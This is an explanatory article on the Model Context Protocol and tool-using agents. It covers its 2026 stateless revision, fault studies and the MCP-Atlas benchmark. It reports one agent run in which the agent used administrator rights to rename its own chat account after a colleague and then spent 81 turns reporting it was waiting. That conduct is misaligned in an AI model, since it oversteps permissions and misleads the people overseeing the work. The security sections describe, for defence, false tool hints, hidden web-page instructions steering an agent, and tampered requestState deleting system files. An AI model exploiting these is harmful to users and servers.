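# Tool-use and agent protocols such as MCP, and how they fail on long tasks

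## How a model calls a tool and what MCP standardises

Tool use lets a large language model act on other software. The model by itself only produces text, so it cannot read a calendar, query a database or send a message. Developers therefore give it a list of functions, called tools, that it can request, and ordinary software runs the ones it requests. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Any application that implements MCP can use any tool that also implements it. Agents now carry out jobs that take dozens or hundreds of tool calls. In jobs that long, a fault that would hardly matter in a single call can persist, spread to later steps or do damage outside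 the agent.

### One call from start to finish

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state. The harness loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step. The model executes nothing. At each step it works from its context, the text the harness supplies: instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and the results of earlier calls.

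Before the model can call a tool, the harness puts the tool's definition into the context. The example below follows the weather tool in the *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), with a hint added in the last line.

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
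    "properties": {
      "location": {"description": "City name or zip code", "type": "string"}
    }
  },
  "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}
}
```

The model never sees the code behind the tool, so it has to choose by the name and description. The argument schema, under `inputSchema`, is written in JSON Schema, a common notation for how data must be structured. Here it requires one text value named `location`. Software can check a call against the schema and reject one with a missing city, or with a number where text belongs. It cannot detect that the model wrote "Newark" when it should have written "New York", because both are valid text. A wrong database name or payment recipient would pass the same kind of check.

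Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. Instead of answering, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments. The harness picks this up and a connector sends it to the program that offers the tool. Without its identifier and some data about the sender, the message looks like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}}
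```

The program looks up the weather and replies:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "isError": false,
 "content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "Current weather in New York: 72°F, partly cloudy"}]}
```

The harness adds the text of the reply to the context and runs the model again. The model then either answers the user or writes another call. This loop repeats for every call, and even ordinary requests need several rounds. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for help preparing a meeting. The agent may have to check the calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and read documents in Google Drive. Each result joins the same context as the user's instructions, and as long as it stays there, the model reads it at every later step, even if it is wrong.

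The server reports a failed tool call in one of two ways. If the request names an unknown tool or has the wrong structure, the client receives a protocol error with a numeric code. If the tool itself fails, for instance because a departure date is in the past, the client receives an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and text explaining the problem. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing these explanations to the model, which can then correct its arguments and try again.

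Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, provoked 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers and recorded what a program could learn from the servers' replies. In 18 cases the machine-readable fields showed that something had failed. In the other three they indicated success, although the text reported an error. The fields never gave a specific cause, and no reply made clear, even in its text, whether it was safe to send the same request again. Mehan deliberately avoided overloading the servers, so the sample has no timeouts or half-finished operations, where knowing whether a retry is safe matters most. But the specification has no standard field for that information either. Recovery from a failed call therefore depends largely on how well the model interprets the reply's text.

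### Hints about what a tool does

A harness needs information about a tool's side effects as well as its arguments. A side effect is a change outside the agent that may be permanent, such as deleting a folder, whereas looking up the weather is harmless. MCP lets a tool's author attach hints about side effects to the tool's definition. The protocol's maintainers discussed these hints in March on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026).

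| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | true | Treat the output with suspicion |

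An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints changes things, may destroy them and is unsafe to repeat. But many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The server's developer writes the hints, and the protocol doesn't check them against what the code does. An attacker can publish a tool that deletes files and mark it as read-only, and an application that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools will run it without asking the user. A false hint is dangerous when it makes a tool look safer than it is. Marking a harmless tool as destructive only causes a needless prompt, but if a payment tool is falsely marked as idempotent, a harness that retries after an error may pay twice. An application therefore most needs to be able to trust the hints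 that would save the most effort, such as those that let it skip a prompt or retry a call.

This problem came up as soon as the hints were proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers completely. The maintainers compromised by requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. This works for a company that runs its own servers behind its own login, since it knows who wrote the hints, but it helps much less with a server found on the internet. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions, so a user who installs an unknown server has in effect vouched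 for its hints.

To guarantee that a tool cannot leak data, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). They do not present hints as a safeguard. The specification also recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but "should" is weaker than "must" in technical standards, so an application can leave the person out and still conform.

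### The integration problem

A model can call tools without a shared protocol. OpenAI offered function calling and ChatGPT plug-ins in 2023, but connectors for these were specific to the vendor. A company that wanted its database to work with several AI applications had to write and maintain a connector for each one. Connecting M applications to N tools this way takes up to M × N connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of about M + N implementations. For 10 applications and 200 tools, that is about 210 implementations instead of up to 2,000 connectors.

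The real saving is smaller, because nobody needs every combination and both sides have to keep up with changes to the protocol, but the argument for a standard doesn't depend on the exact figures. Anthropic made that argument in the release announcement, complaining that every new data source required its own custom implementation. David Soria Parra, MCP's other creator, told Stack Overflow (2026) that the idea came from his frustration at having to copy material into and out of the prompt. In an earlier interview with Latent Space, he described the same M times N problem and said he had been working on something related to the Language Server Protocol when he had the idea. That older standard solved a similar problem by connecting M code editors with N programming languages, as NSHipster's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains.

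MCP divides the work among three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool, and it includes the harness. Clients run inside the host and connect it to servers, the programs that offer the tools. The architecture chapter of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification pairs each client with exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. A server can be a remote service or a process on the user's own computer, even a small script.

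A server can offer three kinds of thing:

- Tools are functions that the model can decide to call.
- Resources are content for the context, such as a file or the layout of a database.
- Prompts are reusable templates with blanks to fill in.

A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that lists the tables, and a prompt for writing a monthly report. Most problems on long tasks involve tools, because the model chooses when to call them and they can change things outside the agent. MCP covers the connection between an agent and its tools. Developers can use a separate open standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), when one agent hands work to another.

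### From one company's project to a shared standard

Soria Parra proposed the protocol to Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November. Willison (2024), writing on the day of the release, noted that the first working version ran in the Claude Desktop app, which started servers as processes on the same machine. Support for remote servers and authorization followed in March 2025. OpenAI adopted MCP that month, and Google announced its support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The largest technical change came in July 2026, when the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls now gives the model a handle, an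 identifier to pass back later.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that the protocol's official software libraries were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because a build system may fetch the same library many times a day. Figures for actual calls are harder to find, but the Agentic AI Foundation reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January. That figure covers one company's product and does not show how many of the calls succeeded.

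### What "model-agnostic" means

Developers often describe MCP as model-agnostic, which is accurate in the sense that any model can connect. The analytics company PostHog publishes running statistics on who calls its MCP server in its *MCP leaderboard*. In one week's figures, Anthropic's models made 64.8 per cent of the calls, OpenAI's 32.1 per cent and xAI's 2.1 per cent. These shares are approximate because most agents report their own model. The calls came through many harnesses, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and PostHog did not have to write a connector for each.

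According to the Model Context Protocol project's official overview, MCP standardises only the exchange of context, and each application decides how to use the model and how to manage what the model reads. Two models can receive the same definition and the same result and act quite differently. In a small test, Mehan gave the 21 recorded failures to two small open models, five times each, and asked them to choose a recovery policy, such as correcting the request, logging in or waiting. Given only the original error, Llama 3.2 picked the preferred policy in 42 of 105 decisions and Qwen 3.5 in 6. Qwen wrongly chose to repeat the identical request 24 times, and Llama did so once. When the message stated the right policy in a sentence, Llama followed it every time and Qwen in only 30 of 105 decisions.

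The models had 3.2 and 0.8 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and they only chose labels without repairing anything. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would do. The gap between their scores is still informative because both models used the same protocol and received the same error messages.

Stronger models have trouble for other reasons. In ShiftMag's *MCP Co-Creator Explains Why MCP Needs More Than the Protocol to Scale*, Soria Parra says one is that when a host loads too many tools at once, their descriptions overlap and the model chooses among them unreliably. In some setups, the list of tools alone takes up more than a fifth of the context. He recommends that hosts let the model discover tools as it needs them, which means changing the host, not the protocol.

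A model can also know what a tool does without knowing how to do a job with it. A tool called `issue_refund` may have a perfect schema that doesn't include the rule that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's signature. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced a partial remedy in November, an extension that lets a server publish written guidance, or "skills", alongside its tools. Claude loads a skill only when it needs one. The feature is in public beta, and a model may still not follow the guidance.

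### What makes a task long

Such weaknesses matter more as tasks get longer. If every call succeeds with probability *p*, the calls are independent and the agent cannot recover from an error, the chance of getting through *n* calls without a failure is *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per call, that is about 90 per cent for ten calls and 37 per cent for a hundred. Real agents can do better than this because they recover from many errors, but they can also do worse because they build on earlier mistakes, which makes further errors more likely.

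Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. A booking that takes eight calls can meet this definition if the fifth call needs a reference number from the second and a failure at the seventh means cancelling the fourth. The number of calls is a poor definition of a long task, because an agent can read a hundred files in a row without any step depending on another.

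For the length of a particular run there are several measures, and they can diverge widely:

- The number of tool calls counts the occasions for a mistake.
- The number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, determines how full the context gets.
- Elapsed time matters because the world changes in the meantime and logins expire.
- The number of external changes shows how much somebody may have to undo.

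Benchmarks test different aspects of long tasks. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending business, and each decision is simple but runs exceed 20 million tokens. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, instead sets time limits of up to eight hours. A good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on the other.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. The two actions that did the damage, renaming the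 account and messaging the wrong colleague, were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent. Monitoring external changes instead of counting calls would have left only those two events to check.

This run was long largely because it failed. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a task requires from the number a run takes, because repeated errors can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A log with hundreds of calls may therefore come from a demanding task or from an easy one that went wrong early.

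## Long tasks over stateless calls: the July 2026 revision of MCP

A task whose later steps depend on earlier ones needs somewhere to keep its state. If an agent fills a shopping basket over twenty calls and pays on the twenty-first, the server has to identify which basket the payment is for. Until July 2026, an MCP server could tie such state to a session, a record it opened when a client connected. The revision of 28 July 2026 (version 2026-07-28) replaced sessions with handles, and each request is now self-contained.

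### The same call before and after

Suppose the weather server from the previous section runs remotely and the client reaches it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Under version 2025-11-25, the client had to begin with a handshake:

```
POST /mcp

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"initialize",
 "params":{"clientInfo":{"name":"my-app","version":"1.0"},
           "capabilities":{},
           "protocolVersion":"2025-11-25"}}
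```

The server replied with a session identifier, the client confirmed, and every later request had to carry that identifier in a header:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b

{"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"arguments":{"location":"New York"},"name":"get_weather"},
 "id":2,"jsonrpc":"2.0"}
```

Under version 2026-07-28, one request is enough:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Name: get_weather
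Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"arguments":{"location":"New York"},"name":"get_weather",
  "_meta":{
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{},
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":{"name":"my-app","version":"1.0"}}},
 "id":1,"jsonrpc":"2.0"}
```

The client now repeats in every request's `_meta` block what it used to send once. According to the list of changes in the MCP specification, a client can also ask for a server's abilities in advance with an optional `server/discover` request. The client adds the `_meta` block itself, so these changes are invisible to the model.

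### What sessions cost

A busy remote server usually runs as several identical instances behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. The instance that answered the handshake kept the session in its own memory, so every later request had to reach that same instance. Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*, describes the simplest case, in which two instances take requests in turn and each request has a one-in-two chance of reaching the right one. At those odds, ten consecutive calls would all reach the right instance about once in a thousand attempts.

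Operators could work around this by setting the load balancer to send each client to the same instance every time (sticky routing), or by building a session store that all instances shared. Sticky routing still failed whenever an instance restarted, for example to install an update, because the session disappeared with the process. The old rules called for clients to open a new session, which could lose the basket from the old one. Madabhushi notes that some clients never implemented this recovery and stopped with an error.

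Even a session that survived was an unreliable place for a long task's state, because the specification didn't define when a session began or ended. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, describes how differently clients handled them. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai had done the same until recently. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit. Web clients typically opened one per page load, and almost no client resumed an old session after a restart. In ChatGPT, a basket tied to the session would have been lost before the agent could add a second item. In a desktop application, two unrelated conversations could have added items to the same basket.

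A session also allowed only one of each thing an agent used, such as a browser or a shopping basket. Alexander gives the example of an agent that starts several subagents, helper agents that each take part of the job, to research products for one order. The subagents should share a basket, but each needs its own browser. In a shared session they disturb each other's browsing, and in separate sessions they end up with separate baskets.

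Sessions also added traffic. A server could change its list of tools during a session, so a client couldn't safely reuse a list from an earlier one. Ten subagents working with five servers might have to fetch 50 lists, instead of the five they would need now.

### A basket with an identifier

The revision leaves the server's developer to manage state and recommends a pattern that many web services already use. A tool creates the basket and returns a handle, and every later call passes that handle as an argument. The sequence below adapts Alexander's example.

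| Tool the model calls | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `create_basket` | none | `basket_id`: `bsk_a1b2c3` |
| `add_item` | `basket_id`: `bsk_a1b2c3`, `sku`: `shoes` | Added shoes to `bsk_a1b2c3` (1 item) |
| `checkout` | `basket_id`: `bsk_a1b2c3` | Order placed |

The server keeps the basket itself in a database that all instances can reach, so any of them can handle any step. MCP has no special type for handles, so `basket_id` is an ordinary string in the protocol's messages, first in a result and then in an argument. GitHub's official server had long worked this way with pull request numbers, and Stripe's with customer identifiers.

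In the release announcement on the Model Context Protocol Blog, the maintainers say that handles work better than session state hidden in the connection, because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another. An agent can give the same `basket_id` to three subagents and let each open its own browser. Handles also remain in the conversation's transcript, so a user who reopens the chat the next day, perhaps on another device, gets the basket back. The announcement includes no measurements to show that handles work better.

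Madabhushi argues that visible state helps the people who check an agent's work. In a session-based shop, `checkout` took no arguments, so a person asked to approve the irreversible purchase couldn't see from the call what the agent was buying, and anyone reading the log later had to work it out from earlier calls. He describes a similar problem with a server that had one tool for selecting an environment, such as production or staging, and another for reading its logs. If two calls selected different environments at nearly the same time, the result depended on which arrived last. When the environment is an argument, the call shows which system it will access, and the order no longer matters.

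### Lost, confused and leaked handles

These advantages depend on the model copying the handle correctly throughout the task. Alexander's proposal describes three ways this can go wrong.

The agent can lose the handle. When a context fills up, many harnesses replace older parts of it with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits `bsk_a1b2c3`, the basket still exists but the agent can't refer to it. Alexander replies that compaction would also make the model forget what was in a session's basket. That is true, but with a working session the next `checkout` would still find the basket. Without the handle, the agent may start a second basket and abandon the first. This hardly matters for a basket, but if the handle refers to a rented cloud machine, someone keeps paying for it.

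The proposal's remedy is a tool such as `list_baskets`, which lets the model find what it created earlier, but servers don't have to offer one. Alexander also expects clients to preserve handles during compaction. They can't do so systematically yet, because the protocol has no way to mark a string as a handle, which the proposal leaves to future work.

The model can also confuse handles. Alexander says that current models reliably carry file paths, web addresses and long random identifiers through a conversation, though the proposal cites no tests. Even if a model copied a handle correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of runs with 200 calls would contain at least one miscopied handle. A miscopied random handle will almost certainly match nothing, so the server returns an error and the model can try again. The wording of that error matters, because "Basket `bsk_a1b2c3` has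 expired" shows the model that it needs to create a new basket, while "invalid argument" tends to lead to pointless retries.

Choosing the wrong valid handle is worse, because it produces no error. Madabhushi considers a user with three open carts whose agent checks out the wrong one. An ownership check doesn't help, since all three belong to the same user. He suggests giving carts readable names, such as "Birthday gifts" and "Office supplies", and having every change to a cart return its name and number of items. The model, or a person watching, can then notice the mistake before the purchase.

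Finally, a handle can leak because it appears in chat logs, subagent prompts and anything the agent writes, whereas session identifiers travelled in a header that the model never saw. *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026) warns that someone could copy a handle from a Jira ticket and use it. It also warns that a malicious tool could return a handle chosen by the attacker for the model to use instead of the right one.

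Alexander replies that a handle should only name a resource, as the address of a Google document does, and that the server should check on every call whether the logged-in user may access that resource. This check stops both of Pik's attacks as long as the attacker's account and the user's don't share access to anything. The check fails if hidden instructions in a web page lead the agent to another of the user's own baskets, because the user is allowed to open that one too. A server without a login can't check who is calling, so anyone who has the handle has access. For such servers, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 random bits, which makes them too hard to guess, and a limited lifetime.

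### Work that outlasts a request

Some work continues long after the call that started it. If a server needs ten minutes to produce an export, a client that waits on an open connection may time out first. The Tasks extension, an optional addition to MCP, lets the server answer immediately with a handle for the job. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, sets out how it works:

1. The client indicates in its request that it supports tasks, and the server decides whether to run this particular call as one.
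2. The server returns a `taskId`, a status and a suggested interval between status checks.
3. The client calls `tasks/get` at that interval. The status is `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`.
4. If the task needs input, such as approval for a deployment, the client sends it with `tasks/update`.
5. The client can ask the server to stop with `tasks/cancel`, and the server complies if it can.

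A client that loses its connection can reconnect and continue with the same `taskId`. The client does the polling, so the job doesn't depend on a model copying an identifier through hundreds of steps. But if the client loses the `taskId`, the protocol has no way to look it up. An experimental version of Tasks had a method for listing tasks. The maintainers removed it because a server couldn't safely limit the list to the right client without sessions, as the Model Context Protocol project explained in May.

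The revision made ordinary calls slightly more fragile when a connection breaks. The old version let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. In the new version, the client loses the reply and has to send the call again as a new request. Resending is harmless for a weather report but risky for a payment, since MCP's errors don't indicate whether a retry is safe. Tasks reduce this risk only if the client received the `taskId` before the connection broke.

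### When the server has a question

A server sometimes needs an answer in the middle of a call, for example a confirmation before it places an order. In the old design, it sent the client a request and kept the original call open while the user decided. This needed a lasting connection to one server instance, so servers that already ran without sessions struggled to offer mid-call questions. Supabase, a database company that had this problem, told the Model Context Protocol Blog that it plans to use the new method to ask users before it creates a project that costs money or runs a query that deletes data.

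The new method is called multi-round-trip requests. Instead of waiting, the server ends the call with a result that contains its question. For `checkout` it might look like this:

```json
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {
   "confirm": {
     "method": "elicitation/create",
     "params": {
       "mode": "form",
       "message": "Place the order for 3 items?",
       "requestedSchema": {
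         "type": "object",
         "properties": {"confirmed": {"type": "boolean"}},
         "required": ["confirmed"]}}}},
 "requestState": "..."}
```

The client shows the question to the user, then resends the original `checkout` call under a new request number, with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. That field holds whatever the server needs to resume, so a different instance can finish the call.

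A server can't always rely on this for human approval. It isn't allowed to send the question to a client that hasn't declared support for such questions. The specification also lets the client gather answers "from the user or other sources", so a reply containing `confirmed: true` doesn't show whether a person clicked a button or a program filled in the form.

The returned state creates its own security problem, because the server sends its record of an unfinished operation to the client and later acts on what the client returns. In an example from *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026), a server that is about to delete three files stores the text `{"step": 1, "files": ["a","b","c"], "op": "delete"}` in the state and asks for confirmation. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and the file list to `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Unix system's user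 accounts. A server that doesn't verify the returned state would treat the deletion as already confirmed by the user and delete that file.

The final text of Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore obliges servers to treat returned state as if an attacker controlled it. It contains these rules:

| Danger | What the server does | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The client alters the state | Protects it cryptographically and rejects it if the check fails | Must, if the state affects permissions, access to resources or business logic |
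| Another user submits it | Records the user's identity in the state and compares it | Should |
| Someone submits it much later | Sets a short expiry time | Should |
| Someone attaches it to a different request | Records the method and a digest of the main arguments | Should |
| Someone submits it twice | Keeps its own record of what it has accepted | Must, where the state may be used only once |

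To protect the state cryptographically, the server can, for instance, add a code computed with a secret key. A client without the key can't produce a valid code for altered text. Base64 encoding only makes the state look scrambled and doesn't protect it. The rule against double use matters most for orders and payments, because state that passes every other check could still trigger the same purchase twice. Körbächer also points out that the protocol lets a server ask questions forever, so developers have to limit the number of rounds.

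### Who has to keep it secure

Several security writers object that the revision moves responsibility for protection from the protocol to the many people who write servers. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri conclude in *The New MCP Specification* that building the critical security boundaries is now "entirely up to the developers". They work for Akamai, which sells this kind of protection, and wrote before the final release. They worry about tampering with returned state and about servers that trust what a client writes in `_meta`. The block carries no signature, and a client can put `{"tenant": "admin", "authenticated": true}` there. They also describe how an attacker can overload a server with little effort by starting resource-intensive tasks and disconnecting.

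Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, similarly argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read or insert a handle holds a valid credential. This is true for servers that accept a handle without checking who sent it. If a server does check, a stolen handle alone does not grant access.

Alexander argues that handles are more exposed than session identifiers but create no new class of vulnerability. The strongest evidence for this is a flaw in the old system. Pik's comparison of the two designs describes session identifiers as bound to a user or connection, but MCP's official Python library looked up a session by its identifier without checking that the request came from the user who had opened it, so any other logged-in user with a leaked identifier could have taken over the session. Developers therefore needed to check ownership before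 the revision too, though many may not have realised it.

Some of what the critics say also supports the maintainers. Zavodchik and colleagues credit the revision with ending the theft of protocol sessions and stopping servers from sending users unprompted questions, and they welcome its stricter authorization rules.

The amount of work left to developers depends on the kind of state. The specification has binding rules for `requestState`, and the official Python library now applies some of them automatically. The library seals the state before it leaves the server and verifies it on return, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation page *request_state*. Handles lack this protection. The protocol doesn't recognise them, so it can't require an ownership check or an expiry date, and Alexander's advice on both is optional. The Agentic AI Foundation concedes that the design "puts more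 responsibility on tool authors". The critics are right about this, and it affects long tasks in particular, because a handle may stay in use for days, while returned state should expire soon after the question.

### What breaks in practice

Two studies of bug reports give an idea of how much trouble the revision can prevent. Both cover servers built before it.

For *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) collected data in September 2025 from 473 actively maintained GitHub repositories. They selected the 200 repositories with the most fault reports, filtered the discussions by keyword and read 2,016 of them. Of these, 833 described a fault that occurred while an MCP server was running. Two researchers independently sorted the 833 into 11 categories and 27 subcategories, and disagreed on only 52. Faults in tools were the most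 common, with 192 cases (23.0 per cent), followed by data and schemas with 147 (17.6 per cent) and state and configuration with 143 (17.2 per cent).

The team then asked about 1,200 developers which faults they had met, and 55 replied. At least a quarter of the respondents recognised each subcategory. Faults in running a tool were the most familiar, at 73 per cent, followed by faults in returning its result, at 67 per cent. The paper's abstract says that respondents had met 20 of the 27 subcategories on average, but its detailed results give 44 per cent, or about 12. The 20 may be out of the 45 faults listed in the questionnaire, which the researchers later merged into 27, since 20 out of 45 is 44 per cent. The respondents were also few and chose to take part.

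Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, published a second taxonomy in March 2026. They started from 279 repositories that use MCP's Python library and had a language model pick out the bug reports, which left 3,282 after filtering. They grouped these by topic and examined by hand the 407 that concerned MCP. Some reports described several faults, so the total came to 419 labels:

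| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server and its tools | 133 | 31.7 per cent |
| Server and host | 120 | 28.6 per cent |
| Setting up the server | 115 | 27.4 per cent |
| Documentation | 29 | 6.9 per cent |
| General programming | 22 | 5.3 per cent |

Only three labels concern session handling. Another 16 concern timing between host and server, such as requests that arrive before the server is ready or long jobs that block everything behind them. Even if the revision had prevented all 19, it would have removed under 5 per cent of the total. Public bug reports are a poor guide to how often faults occur, and developers may have avoided sessions because they were so unreliable. But a survey in Alexander's proposal also suggests that few servers relied on sessions. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, classified by a language model, 90 per cent did not use the session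 identifier in their own code and 2.5 per cent stored application state under it.

Set against the final list of changes, the fault classes in the two taxonomies divide roughly as follows.

| Fault class | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|
| Failed or incomplete handshakes | Gone, although client and server can still lack a common version |
| Stale, missing or reused session identifiers | Gone, but lost or mistaken handles can cause similar trouble |
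| Time limits too short for long jobs | Fewer, where both sides support Tasks |
| Cancelled work that keeps running | Possible as before, since the server need not be able to stop |
| Missing ownership and permission checks | Remain, and matter more |
| Wrong arguments, schema mismatches and failed tools | Remain |
| Missing programs, wrong paths and bad settings | Remain |

The faults disappear only when client and server both use the new version, and many still support the old one. Some faults that sound like session problems will also persist. Owotogbe and colleagues' category for faults during an active session includes ordinary programming mistakes, such as starting a second event loop while one is already running. Developers who had encountered faults of this kind rated them major or critical in 77 per cent of cases.

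The revision also does little about the faults developers meet most often. In Taraghi and colleagues' survey, the most common were faults in handling tools' responses, which two-thirds of respondents had encountered. These include responses that are in the wrong format or too large for the model's context. Owotogbe and colleagues also found servers that returned a correctly formed success message although the tool had failed, and three of the servers' replies in Mehan's test did the same. An agent that receives such a message has no reason to try again, and it may build the rest of a long task on a step that failed.

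## Success once and success every time: MCP-Atlas and ThinkingBox

Bug reports show which parts of a system break. To measure how often an agent finishes its job, researchers give many models the same tasks and count the successes. The data company Scale AI built MCP-Atlas to measure whether a model can find and combine the right tools to answer a question. Microsoft's ThinkingBox has a model attempt each task twenty times, and its results differ greatly depending on whether the model must succeed once or in all twenty runs.

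### Questions that need several servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers, which offer 220 tools in total. A task takes three to six tool calls, usually to more than one server. In about a third of the tasks, the right next call depends on what an earlier one returned. The model sees 10 to 25 tools at a time, including five to ten plausible distractors, and the request never names a tool.

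One request was for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, along with the start date and locality of the company's own campaign with the highest engagement rate. The model GLM 4.5 found the abstract, searched one server for the campaign and told the user that it couldn't find the data. The data was in Notion, which the model could also have searched. GPT-5 searched Notion and found three campaigns tied for the highest rate.

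To grade an answer, Scale splits the correct solution into separate claims, five in this example. A second model, the judge, gives the agent's final answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each claim, and an average of at least 0.75 is a pass. GLM 4.5 averaged 0.4 and failed. The agent may take any route, and an early mistake doesn't lower the score if the final answer is right. Bandi and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators on 100 tasks and found that it agreed with the majority 78 per cent of the time. The judge is therefore fairly noisy, but the ranking of the models stayed the same when the team moved the pass mark to 0.65 or 0.85.

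### From 62.3 to 88.1 per cent

GPT-5 scored 44.5 per cent when Scale AI launched MCP-Atlas in September 2025. In the first paper, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3 per cent. By October 2026, the top three models on Scale AI's leaderboard were Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 88.1 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2 and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so their order is uncertain.

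The models have clearly improved, but Scale also changed the test in April 2026. It upgraded the judge and began to retry calls that failed because of a passing fault in a tool. It also replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. A model can make several calls in one turn, so the old limit had put models that make one call at a time at a disadvantage. Scale then scored the older models again:

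| Model | First paper | After April 2026 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3 per cent | 69.8 per cent | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8 per cent | 59.5 per cent | 15.7 |
| o3-pro | 43.6 per cent | 44.5 per cent | 0.9 |

Old scores can't be converted into new ones with a fixed correction, because Sonnet 4.5 and o3-pro were practically level under the old rules and 15 points apart under the new ones. Scale has not published how much each change contributed. The models' settings may also have mattered, since the new table lists Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode on. The fairest comparison uses only new scores, which show the best result rising by about 18 points from Opus 4.5 to Muse Spark 1.1, rather than the 26 points obtained by mixing old and new scores. The share of failed tasks fell from 30 to 12 per cent.

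### How the failures change

Bandi and colleagues used a model to assign each failed task to one of four categories. Tool-use failures include choosing the wrong tool, passing wrong arguments and calling no tool at all. In a failure of task understanding, the tested model typically stops early or misses part of the request. The other two categories are a wrong final answer after correct calls, and faulty reasoning about what the tools returned. The table compares the best model in the paper, which failed 37.7 per cent of tasks, with one of the weakest, which failed 96.6 per cent. The shares of all tasks are calculated from these failure rates.

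| Category | Gemini 2.5 Flash: share of failures | Share of all tasks | Claude Opus 4.5: share of failures | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 68.5 per cent | 66.2 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 17.9 per cent |
| Task understanding | 22.5 per cent | 21.7 per cent | 36.0 per cent | 13.6 per cent |
| Final answer | 5.5 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 11.0 per cent | 4.1 per cent |
| Logic | 3.5 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 5.5 per cent | 2.1 per cent |

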